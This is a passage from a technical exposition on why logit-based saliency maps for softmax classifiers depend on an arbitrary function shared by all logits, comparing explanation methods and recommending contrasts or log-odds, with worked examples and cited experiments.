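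Consider a regression that models how people vote among three parties. With party C as the reference, the income coefficient for party B describes how income affects the choice between B and C. With party A as the reference, the coefficient for B may have the opposite sign, as it does for class 2 in the table, though the model predicts the same votes. The common function $g$ must be linear in this regression, so fixing one party's coefficient vector removes all the freedom in choosing $g$. In a deep network, $g$ can be far more complicated, and a convention has to fix it at every input.

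The conventions also have counterparts in compositional data analysis, which studies quantities whose relative sizes are all that matter, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. The exponentials of the logits are such quantities, since adding the same constant to every logit multiplies them all by the same factor. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) describes three log-ratio transformations, which it traces to a 1986 book by Aitchison. The pairwise log-ratio compares two components, the additive log-ratio compares every component with a common one, and the centred log-ratio compares each component with the geometric mean of them all. Applied to class probabilities, they give, respectively, the difference between two logits, the logits relative to a reference class, and the centred logits.

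In linear models, a combination of parameters is called *estimable* if the data can determine it, even when they can't determine each parameter separately. Suppose an agronomist describes the average yield under fertiliser $i$ as $\mu + \alpha_i$, an overall level plus an effect. Subtracting 1 from $\mu$ and adding 1 to every $\alpha_i$ changes no predicted yield, so no amount of data can determine $\alpha_1$. The difference $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ is estimable because any such shift cancels. *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* defines estimable functions as linear combinations of the parameters that don't depend on which constraint the analyst uses to fit the model.

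That work concerns age-period-cohort models, which relate the rate of a disease to people's age, the calendar year and their year of birth. Age plus year of birth equals the calendar year (ignoring birthdays), so adding $t$ to the yearly trends for age and birth year and subtracting $t$ from the trend for the calendar year leaves every predicted rate unchanged. None of the three trends is therefore estimable on its own, but the sum of the calendar-year and birth-year trends is, and epidemiologists call it the net drift. Its weights add up to two, so it isn't a contrast. Which combinations are estimable depends on the redundancy in the model. For logits, the redundancy is an equal shift, so the estimable combinations are those whose weights add up to zero.

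Epidemiologists have had the same problem with conventions. *Time trends in exposure of cattle to bovine spongiform encephalopathy*, which applies these models to mad cow disease in France and Italy, warns that different arbitrary constraints can give completely different estimates that fit the same data equally well. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* calls such constraints "ad hoc identification" and objects that making the age effects sum to zero ties them to the age groups in the data, so the constraint doesn't carry over easily to data with other age groups. Centred logits depend on the list of classes in the same way, as adding the fourth class showed.

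The work on cattle also describes how to use the data to choose between sets of constraints. If each set imposes more constraints than identification requires, some sets may fit the data better than others. But the extra constraints are assumptions about the world, and they can be wrong. For a softmax classifier, setting the logit of class 3 to zero at every input does not restrict the class probabilities, but setting the logit of class 2 to zero as well would force the two classes to have equal probabilities.

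### Rescaled logits and rewritten hidden layers

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the probabilities, unlike adding a constant to all of them. People often divide all the logits by a number $T$, the *temperature*, before the softmax, for example to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy. With $T = 2$, the three-class example at $(1, 1)$ has the logits 1, 0 and $-0.5$, and the probability of class 1 falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The probabilities determine the scale of the logits, since $\log(p_i/p_j)$ is now half as large, but the predicted class alone does not, since the order of the classes stays the same.

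Doubling the temperature also halves every derivative that compares classes using fixed weights, so the derivative for class 1 against class 3 drops from 3 to 1.5. A heat map of such a contrast would keep its pattern but lose intensity. The derivative of the log-probability of class 1, however, rises from 0.35 to 0.44, because the classifier is less certain, which gives the other classes more weight in the comparison.

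The logits don't determine the activations and weights that produce them. The last layer computes the logits $W a(x) + b$ from the activations $a(x)$. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace the activations by $M a(x)$ and the weights by $W M^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so every logit and its gradient with respect to the input stay the same. This freedom therefore can't explain why the gradient of a logit is unidentifiable. Lee and Kondor add that shifting the activations by a constant also leaves the logits unchanged if we adjust the biases $b$ to compensate.

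Explanations in terms of individual activations do change. Lee and Kondor study probes, small models that predict some property from a network's hidden state, and argue that a family of probes should be able to give the same scores after such a change of coordinates. In their tests, quadratic probes with all their terms reproduced the scores to machine precision. Probes restricted to a few terms failed, because a property that needs few terms in one set of coordinates may need many in another.

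The derivative of the difference between two logits still depends on the choice of coordinates. If the last layer in the three-class example receives $x_1$ as an activation, the difference between the logits of class 1 and class 3 has a derivative of 3 with respect to that activation. If the previous layer instead outputs $x_1/10$ and the last layer's weights are ten times as large, the derivative with respect to the activation is 30. The derivative with respect to the input $x_1$ is 3 in both networks.

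## What the added function does to each explanation method

Most of the methods in question take a function of the input, such as a logit, and return one number per pixel or region. Write $E(F)$ for the map that a method returns for the function $F$ at a given input. The method is *linear* if the map of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. For a linear method, adding $g$ to every logit has a simple effect:

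$$E(f_i + g) = E(f_i) + E(g).$$

The extra map $E(g)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when we subtract one class's map from another's.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, lists linearity among the desirable properties of an attribution method. Linearity is a sensible requirement when the probabilities determine the function being explained, but for a logit it guarantees that the explanation includes the full attribution map of the arbitrary added function.

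### Five linear methods

The three-class example has logits $2x_1$, $0$ and $-x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on the probabilities. Several methods would give the same numbers with a linear $g$, so suppose we add $g = 3x_1x_2^2$ to all three logits. We explain class 1 at the input $(2, 1)$, where adding $g$ raises the first logit from 4 to 10.

The plain gradient becomes $\nabla_x f_i + \nabla_x g$, as before. Multiplying each entry by the value of its feature gives *input times gradient*, which becomes

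$$x \odot \nabla_x f_i + x \odot \nabla_x g,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero whatever $g$ is. This is no advantage, because the zero appears even where the feature matters. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball.

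Input times gradient also depends on how the image is encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel value in images of handwritten digits and adjusted the network's first-layer biases to compensate. The outputs and gradients stayed the same, but input times gradient gave different maps. Comparing two logits would not remove this dependence, because the gradient is still multiplied by $x$.

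SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\varepsilon_m$ added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_i(x + \varepsilon_m) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla_x g(x + \varepsilon_m).$$

With many copies, the second average is close to the gradient of a blurred version of $g$. Blurring removes ripples much narrower than the noise, but it hardly affects a slowly varying $g$ and leaves the gradient of a linear $g$ unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues found, by shifting the input, that SmoothGrad inherits the sensitivity of the method it averages. The formula gives the same result for shifts of the logits.

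Integrated Gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often a black image. The score of feature $k$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(F) = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. After the shift they add up to

$$f_i(x) - f_i(x') + g(x) - g(x').$$

In the example with the baseline $(0, 0)$, the total increases from 4 to 10. The scores are complete in both cases, so checking their sum would not reveal a problem.

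Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with equal outputs at every input get the same map. Whether this requirement applies to the original and shifted classifiers depends on what counts as the output. Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for functions with values between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, and the two classifiers' maps agree when computed from probabilities. If the outputs are the logits, the two networks are different functions, so the requirement doesn't apply. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Integrated Gradients has to use probabilities.

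Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, need no gradients at all. All features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when it switches:

$$\phi_k(F) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F(S_\pi^k \cup \{k\}) - F(S_\pi^k)\big],$$

where $S_\pi^k$ is the set of features that come before $k$ in the order $\pi$. As Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets out, Shapley values are linear and complete, and they give zero to a feature that never changes the output. In the example, $x_2$ never changes a probability, but it does change the new logit, so its Shapley value is no longer zero.

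The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for class 1 at $(2, 1)$.

| Method | Original logit $2x_1$ | Added function $g$ | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (3, 12) | (5, 12) |
| Input times gradient | (4, 0) | (6, 12) | (10, 12) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.5 | (2, 0) | (3.75, 12) | (5.75, 12) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, 0) | (2, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Shapley values | (4, 0) | (3, 3) | (7, 3) |

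All five methods correctly give $x_2$ a score of zero for the original logit, but none does for the new one. With this $g$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still rank $x_1$ first, but another $g$ could reverse that ranking too.

### Grad-CAM and the corner of the picture

Grad-CAM explains a score in terms of the activations of a convolutional layer rather than the pixels. The layer has many channels, and channel $k$ produces a coarse grid of activations $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each channel a weight, the average of the score's derivatives over all $Z$ positions of the grid, and add up the weighted grids:

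$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial A^k_{pq}}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The final ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they are interested only in regions that raise the class score, and because the maps located objects less accurately without it.

Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM is linear in the score, so adding $g$ adds the Grad-CAM map of $g$. However, the derivatives reflect only what reaches the logits through the chosen layer. If an extra connection bypassed that layer and computed $g$ directly from the pixels, the map would not change.

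In Lerma and Lucas's altered VGG19, $g$ is 10 times the sum of the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, so it does depend on that layer's activations. The logit maps highlighted the top left corner of the picture, while the probability maps did not change.

By the formula above, the logit maps change, but the corner does not necessarily become bright. Lerma and Lucas computed the maps at the last convolutional layer, which has $14 \times 14$ positions and feeds the pooling layer. In each channel, the derivative of $g$ is 10 at one position near the corner and zero elsewhere. Averaging discards the position, so every channel's weight increases by $10/196$. The addition to the map is therefore proportional to the total activation at each position, which may be largest anywhere in the picture. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies derivatives and activations position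 by position instead of averaging the derivatives, so it would put the whole addition in the corner. Under either formula, the logit map changes although the classifier does not, which is the demonstration's main point.

Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a network relies on an irrelevant cue. If a network recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs, a map that highlights the watermark correctly reveals a fault in the network. In the altered VGG19, the new connection does not affect the prediction, so the fault is in the explanation.

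A formula that Cai proves for Grad-CAM before the ReLU shows why the probability maps stayed the same:

$$E(p_i) = p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j \big(E(f_i) - E(f_j)\big).$$

The map of $g$ cancels in every bracket. But the probability map fades when the network is nearly certain of class $i$, as the gradient of the log-probability does. Cai describes a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. For this reason Lerma and Lucas, who generally favour probabilities, accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which collect gradients along a path and are less prone to fading.

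Cai proposes to avoid both problems by explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This prevents the map from fading, but the map then includes the full map of $g$, because $g$ cancels only in the log-probability. The log-odds of the class would be safer because their gradient doesn't fade in this way and $g$ still cancels.

### Absolute values, ReLU and rescaling

A finished heat map has usually gone through further nonlinear steps, such as taking absolute values. When we added $5x_2 - 2x_1$ to the logits of the three-class example, the gradients of classes 1 and 3 changed from $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$ and $(-3, 5)$. The difference between them is $(3, 0)$ in both versions. Taking absolute values before subtracting gives $(1, 0)$ in the original version, which is too small, and $(-3, 0)$ in the new one, which has the wrong sign.

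A ReLU can erase the difference between two classes' maps. Suppose the cat map has the values 3 and 1 in two regions of a picture, and the dog map has 1 and 3. If the common function adds $-4$ to each region, the cat map becomes $-1$ and $-3$, and the dog map becomes $-3$ and $-1$. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map still gives the original difference, 2 and $-2$. But a ReLU sets all four values to zero, so the difference can no longer be recovered from the maps.

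Rescaling causes trouble because each map gets its own factor. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect on class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. In the paper's formulation, each class has a grid of values whose average is its logit. CAM drops the negative values, divides the rest by the largest, and displays the result. A cat map with values 3 and 1 is therefore displayed as 1 and 0.33. Adding 5 to both regions for every class changes no probability, but the displayed values become 1 and 0.75.

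Kim and colleagues note that another kind of rescaling, which sends the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, removes such a constant. But it can't remove a common function whose value differs between regions. If the function adds 0 to the first region and 5 to the second, the cat values change from 3 and 1 to 3 and 6, and the rescaled map changes from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.

Smilkov and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to test how well SmoothGrad separates two objects in the same picture. They computed a map from each object's logit, scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. Unless the two maps have equal ranges before scaling, the scaling changes the common part by a different factor in each map, so the subtraction doesn't fully remove it.

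Subtracting one class's map from the other's before any rescaling removes the added function if the method is linear up to that point. Some variants of Grad-CAM are not linear up to there because they apply a ReLU earlier. LayerCAM, for example, sets negative derivatives to zero before multiplying by the activations. For these methods, the added function has to be removed first, by subtracting one logit from the other and applying the method to the difference.

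### Class activation maps and a sigmoid branch

Oh and Noh trace two faults of class activation maps to the softmax. They use the original form of CAM, in which the last layer averages each channel over the picture and computes the logits as weighted sums of these averages. The map for class $i$ applies the same weights to the grids themselves:

$$M_i(p,q) = \sum_k w_{k,i}\, A^k_{pq}.$$

Adding the same $\delta$ to one channel's weight for every class, as described earlier, adds $\delta A^k_{pq}$ to every map. A positive $\delta$ brightens regions where the channel is active, an effect Oh and Noh call an *additive logit shift*. If $\delta$ is negative and large enough, the weights change sign and those regions can disappear after a ReLU, an effect they call *sign collapse*.

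To fix this, they add a second output branch that copies the structure of the network's final layers but has new weights and replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, $s_i = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$. They train each sigmoid to predict whether the image belongs to its class, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Since an image is a positive example for only one class, the training loss gives positive examples extra weight. They still take the class from the softmax branch, but compute the heat map from the sigmoid branch after setting negative channel weights to zero.

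The new score $z_i$ equals $\log(s_i/(1 - s_i))$, so the sigmoid outputs determine it, as in a two-class network. Adding a common function to all the $z_i$ would change the outputs, and training would penalise the change if it made the outputs worse. But the sigmoid branch is a different classifier from the softmax branch, with different weights on the same features. What raises its score for "cat" may differ from what makes the softmax branch rank "cat" above the other classes.

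Oh and Noh tested the maps on fine-grained classification of birds and cars. They multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the confidence in the predicted class fell, assuming that a faithful map preserves the regions that matter to the prediction. The average drop shrank in 17 of the 20 combinations of network, data set and method, so their claim of improvement "without exception or trade-offs" is too strong. On cars with VGG-16, the average drop fell from 56.1% to 10.0% for Grad-CAM but rose from 31.5% to 43.6% for CAM.

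They also measured how often a box drawn around the bright region matched the object in ImageNet photographs. The table shows the percentage of images where the class was right and the box was accurate enough.

| Network and method | Softmax branch | Sigmoid branch, all weights kept | Sigmoid branch, negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.13 | 40.12 | 43.14 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.04 | 43.24 | 44.68 |
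| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.69 | 39.82 | 49.44 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.14 | 41.11 | 40.34 |

Keeping all the weights helps only for Grad-CAM with VGG-16, although it should help in the other cases too if meaningful signs were the reason for the improvement. For CAM, the sigmoid branch does worse than the softmax branch unless the negative weights are removed. These gains are therefore weak evidence that the shift made the original maps inaccurate. Covering a whole object is also a different goal from identifying what the classifier relied on.

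### Deletion tests

Explanations that remove parts of the image instead of computing gradients have the same problem. If $x^-$ is the image after the removal, the change in the logit is

$$f_i(x^-) - f_i(x) + g(x^-) - g(x).$$

*Score-CAM* (2019) is a variant of CAM that weights each channel by the class score of an image masked with that channel's activations. In a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the "cat" map highlighted both animals when the weights were logits, but separated them when the weights were softmax probabilities. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) measures the effect of removing small groups of pixels. Its maps for similar classes, such as different breeds of dog, looked much alike when computed from logits and rather different when computed from probabilities. These results are consistent with logits having a large common part, though a few related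 classes may share that part, rather than all classes.

Researchers also use removal to judge other explanations. In a deletion test, they rank the pixels by a saliency map, replace the least relevant ones with a constant or random value, and measure the change in the output. The map passes if the change is small. They can also delete the most relevant pixels and look for a large change.

When the output is a logit, a wrong map can pass the test, because $g$ changes both the map and the test result. With $5x_2 - 2x_1$ added to every logit, the first logit in the three-class example is $5x_2$, so the map ranks the irrelevant feature $x_2$ first. At $(1, 1)$, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers this logit from 5 to 0, and setting $x_1$ to zero leaves it at 5, so the test result agrees with the map. The probability of class 1 gives the opposite result, staying at 0.844 when $x_2$ is set to zero and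 falling to 0.333 when $x_1$ is set to zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the change in a logit as a ratio of data densities, and recommend scoring deletion tests by the change in probability or classification accuracy instead. Methods that search for a mask with the least effect on a logit raise the same concern, since they optimise the quantity that a logit-based deletion test measures.

Whether it is better to explain the logit or the probability depends on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that CAM-based methods did better with probabilities, while integration-based methods did better with logits. Results for gradient-based methods fluctuated between the two. If a comparison does not use the same score for every method, its results can therefore reflect the choice of score rather than the methods.

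### Images that maximise a logit

*Activation maximisation* generates a picture of what a network associates with a class. Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image that maximises

$$f_i(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. Adding a common function can make any chosen picture $x^*$ the answer. If we add $g(x) = 2\lambda\, x^* \cdot x - f_i(x)$ to every logit, the quantity to maximise becomes

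$$2\lambda\, x^* \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2 = \lambda \lVert x^* \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert x - x^* \rVert^2,$$

which is largest at $x = x^*$. The ideal "cat" could be a picture of a car, although the network classifies every photograph as before.

In the three-class example with $\lambda = 1$, the search for class 1 leads to $(1, 0)$ with the original logit $2x_1$ and to $(0, 2.5)$ with the shifted logit $5x_2$. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.844 at the first point. At the second, which is supposed to be an ideal example of class 1, it gives all three classes a probability of one third.

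*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still maximises the logit rather than the probability because a high probability may come from low logits for the other classes, which is much the same reason that Simonyan and colleagues gave in 2013. But lowering the other logits can give the same probabilities as raising the logit for the class itself. If the cat, dog and car logits are 2, 1 and 0, raising the cat logit by 1 gives 3, 1 and 0, while lowering the other two by 1 gives 2, 0 and $-1$. The two results differ by 1 for every class, so their probabilities are the same. Maximising the centred logit would make the result independent of $g$, but it would also reward images that lower the other logits, which maximising the original logit was meant to prevent.

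## Explaining one class against the others

For a linear attribution method, subtracting one class's map from another's removes the common function. DeepLIFT used a comparison of this kind from its first version. It compares each activation with its value for a reference input, such as a blank image, and divides the resulting change in the output among the input features. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, pointed out that an activation with the same weight for every class changes all the logits but can't affect the softmax. They therefore subtracted the average row of the last layer's weights from every row:

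$$\bar w_i = w_i - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} w_j.$$

Subtracting the mean over classes from the last layer's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, and an activation that contributes equally to all classes now gets a score of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) corrects the DeepLIFT scores instead of the weights. It subtracts each feature's mean contribution to all classes from its contribution to a given class, and justifies this by the shift invariance of the softmax. Both corrections explain the centred logit, which is the class's logit minus the mean logit over all classes. They agree under DeepLIFT's simpler rule for nonlinear units, because the scores are then linear in the last layer's weights.

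In the three-class example with $5x_2 - 2x_1$ added to every logit, the uncorrected DeepLIFT scores for class 1 at $(1, 1)$, with reference $(0, 0)$, are 0 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$. The mean scores over the three classes are $-1.67$ and 5. Subtracting these means from the class 1 scores gives 1.67 and 0, the same as the corrected scores for the original logits.

In the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues also tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6 by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by their score for the 8 minus their score for the other digit, and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. They then measured the change in the log of the ratio of the two digits' probabilities. This test needs no correction, because a function added to every logit cancels in both the ranking and the measurement. DeepLIFT with its newer rule changed the ratio most.

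### Choosing the rivals

People who ask why a picture shows a cat often want to know why it is a cat rather than a dog. Wang and Wang cite philosophers and social scientists who hold that requests for explanation usually involve such a comparison, and they object that the map of a single logit doesn't provide one. In their opening example, a classifier of bird species gives a photograph a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Grad-CAM's maps for the two logits both highlight the bird. Blurring the regions with negative values in the albatross map should raise the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05. When they chose the regions from a map that compared the albatross with the other classes, the probability rose to 0.835.

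Maps for different classes can be even more alike. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to three pretrained ImageNet classifiers. For each picture, they made a map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs and pooling layers, which pass relevance to the same neurons whichever class the propagation starts from. To correct this, they subtract the map of a virtual class that represents the opposite of the class being explained.

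Subtracting maps does not reliably remove a common function here, because the rule they use in the upper layers ignores negative weights and so is not linear. Suppose two activations both equal 1, and the last layer's weights are $(3, 1)$ for cat and $(1, 3)$ for dog. Both logits are 4, and the rule divides each in proportion to the positive contributions. The cat map is therefore $(3, 1)$, the dog map is $(1, 3)$, and their difference is $(2, -2)$. Subtracting 3 from the first weight of both classes changes no probability. The weights become $(0, 1)$ and $(-2, 3)$, both logits become 1, and both maps become $(0, 1)$. The maps no longer differ, although the classifier still uses the two activations to tell cats from dogs.

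For linear methods, subtraction works, and what remains is to choose the rivals. Wang and Wang describe two earlier choices, the mean of the other logits and the largest of them:

$$f_i - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_i - \max_{j \neq i} f_j.$$

The mean contrast equals the centred logit times $C/(C-1)$, so their maps differ only by that constant factor. The contrast between class $i$ and the other class with the highest logit is positive exactly when the classifier predicts class $i$.

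Wang and Wang propose to weight the rivals by their probabilities. Their *weighted contrast* of the gradients is

$$\nabla_x f_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \nabla_x f_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp f_j}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp f_k} = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_i}.$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, so a function added to every logit cancels. They are the probabilities the classifier would give the other classes if class $i$ were removed.

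For the three-class example with logits $2x_1$, $0$ and $-x_1$, these are the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ at $(1, 1)$:

| Explained quantity | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Contrast with the mean of the rivals | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Contrast with the strongest rival | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Weighted contrast | 2.27 | −1.86 | −2.76 |
| Probability | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.11 |

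The weighted values are close to those for the strongest rival because one rival usually has most of the remaining probability. When two rivals are about equally probable, the weighted contrast includes both, whereas the contrast with the strongest rival switches abruptly from one to the other if their order changes.

Another drawback of comparing a class only with its strongest rival is that the two most probable classes are each other's strongest rivals, so their maps are exact negatives of each other and contain nothing about the third class. In an example from Wang and Wang, a bird's head was evidence for both the most probable class, groove-billed ani, and the third most probable, shiny cowbird. The weighted map for the ani showed that the head was stronger evidence for the cowbird, but the map against the strongest rival did not.

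### From the weighted contrast to the log-odds

Wang and Wang state that for gradients their weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability. To see in what sense, start from the gradient of the probability and separate class $i$ from the rest:

$$\nabla_x p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla_x f_i - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \nabla_x f_j\Big) = p_i\Big((1 - p_i)\nabla_x f_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_j \nabla_x f_j\Big).$$

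Taking the factor $1 - p_i$ out of the bracket turns each $p_j$ into $\alpha_j$:

$$\nabla_x p_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\Big(\nabla_x f_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \nabla_x f_j\Big).$$

The weighted contrast is therefore $\nabla_x p_i$ divided by $p_i(1 - p_i)$. Computing it takes one backward pass rather than one per class. In the table, $p_1(1 - p_1)$ is 0.132, and $0.132 \times 2.27$ gives the 0.30 in the last row.

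The same quotient is the gradient of a familiar function. The log-odds of class $i$ is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = f_i - \log\sum_{j \neq i}\exp f_j,$$

and since the derivative of $\log(p/(1-p))$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, its gradient is exactly the weighted contrast. The log-odds compares class $i$ with all the others together, and is positive when $p_i$ exceeds one half. Explaining it requires no new method, only a different function to differentiate.

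For a given image, Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU are linear in these derivatives, so the identity holds for them too. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, whose replication is discussed below, prove the identity for XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM.

Integrated Gradients is different, because the weights $\alpha_j$ change along the path from the baseline to the input. Wang and Wang avoid the integral by considering ReLU networks without bias terms, where Integrated Gradients for a logit with a baseline of zero reduces to input times gradient. This reduction doesn't hold for the log-odds, even if it holds for the logits. In the cat, dog and car classifier at $(1, 1)$, combining the logits' maps with the final weights gives scores of 0.87 for ears and 0.40 for fur. Applying Integrated Gradients to the log-odds of "cat" gives 0.81 and 0.57. Adding a common function to every logit changes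 neither result, but only the second pair adds up to the change in the log-odds, which is 1.38.

### Logits or probabilities

Shrikumar and colleagues explained logits because probabilities have an upper limit. In their example, a classifier computes a single output $y = x_1 + x_2$ and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid. At the reference input $(0, 0)$, the probability is 0.5. At $(100, 0)$ it is almost 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole increase of 0.5. At $(100, 100)$ the increase is still 0.5, but the two features share it, so the score of $x_1$ drops to 0.25 even though $x_1$ still contributes 100 to $y$.

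This is a good argument against explaining the probability, but it is not a reason to prefer a softmax classifier's logits to its log-odds, because $y$ in the example is the log-odds. With three or more classes, a logit and the log-odds are different functions. Both can grow without limit, but the class probabilities determine only the log-odds.

Lerma and Lucas argue for using the probabilities because training uses them, since the loss for an image depends on only one probability but on every logit. They consider the objection that the logits are the real outputs and the softmax is only a convenient way to display them. They answer that anyone who holds this view would, to be consistent, need a loss that compares the logits with target logits. The usual "cross-entropy with logits" function applies a softmax internally, so it is still a loss on probabilities.

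Their argument rules out the single logit but leaves a choice among the functions of the probability. The gradients of $p_i$, $\log p_i$ and the log-odds all point in the same direction and differ only in length:

$$\nabla_x p_i = p_i\,\nabla_x \log p_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\,\nabla_x \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as $p_i$ approaches 0 or 1. In the three-class example, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 5 reduces the derivative of the first class's probability from 0.30 to 0.00009, while the derivative of its log-odds falls only from 2.27 to 2.01.

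For a single gradient at a single image, this factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling each map before display removes it, unless the computer has already rounded the gradient to zero. This explains why the Grad-CAM maps for the probability and its logarithm were barely distinguishable in an example by Lerma and Lucas, who tried the log-probability as a third target. The maps did differ for RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that collects gradients along a path. The factor changes from point to point along the path, so rescaling the final map can't undo it.

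The same happens in SmoothGrad. If one noisy copy of the image has $p_i = 0.5$ and another has $p_i = 0.999$, explaining the probability gives the first copy's contrast about 250 times the weight of the second's. Explaining the log-odds weights them equally. For path methods, a user may prefer the uneven weighting, since it makes the scores add up to the change in probability.

The log-odds should be computed from the logits, as $f_i - \log\sum_{j \neq i}\exp f_j$, rather than from the probabilities. In 32-bit floating point, $p_i$ rounds to exactly 1 once this difference exceeds about 17, and the formula $\log(p_i/(1 - p_i))$ then divides by zero.

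Even with the common factor removed, a map can be dim. If a region raises the logits of class $i$ and its main rivals equally, its log-odds derivative is zero, however confident the classifier is. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps locate the object better and probability maps contrast the classes better, and they recommend choosing between them case by case. But how well a logit map locates the object depends on how the particular network is built, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can move the map's highlighted region anywhere without changing a prediction.

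### Experiments and a replication

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Wang and Wang changed the pixels of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by a tiny amount in the direction given by the sign of an explanation. They did this for nine pretrained networks and compared the plain logit-gradient with the mean, strongest-rival and weighted contrasts. The weighted contrast raised the probability of the target class and the accuracy the most. Changes in the logit did not match changes in probability or accuracy.

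In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code. In their runs, the weighted and strongest-rival contrasts raised the probability and the accuracy, while the plain gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit.

For small steps, calculus alone predicts that the weighted contrast will raise $p_i$ the most. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the change that raises $p_i$ fastest moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $\nabla_x p_i$. The weighted contrast has the same signs, because it differs from $\nabla_x p_i$ only by a positive factor. For the same reason, following the signs of the logit-gradient raises the logit fastest. The experiment therefore confirms that raising a logit and raising a probability are different goals, but it can't show which goal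 an explanation should serve.

The second experiment used Grad-CAM and a similar method called linear approximation, which multiplies activations by their gradients. Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on five data sets with closely related classes (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars). They selected images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1 and made a map for each of the top two classes. Then they kept only the regions with positive values, or only those with negative values, and replaced the rest with a blurred version, zeros or the mean colour. They measured each class's *relative probability*, its share of the two classes' combined probability. Keeping a class's positive regions should raise this share, and keeping its negative regions should lower it.

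The weighted maps did better than the logit maps in all 120 comparisons. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on the bird data with both kinds of map changing the same number of pixels. For Grad-CAM with blurring, the results were similar to the original results.

| Class and regions kept | Before | After, logit map | After, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
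| First-ranked, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second-ranked, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second-ranked, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

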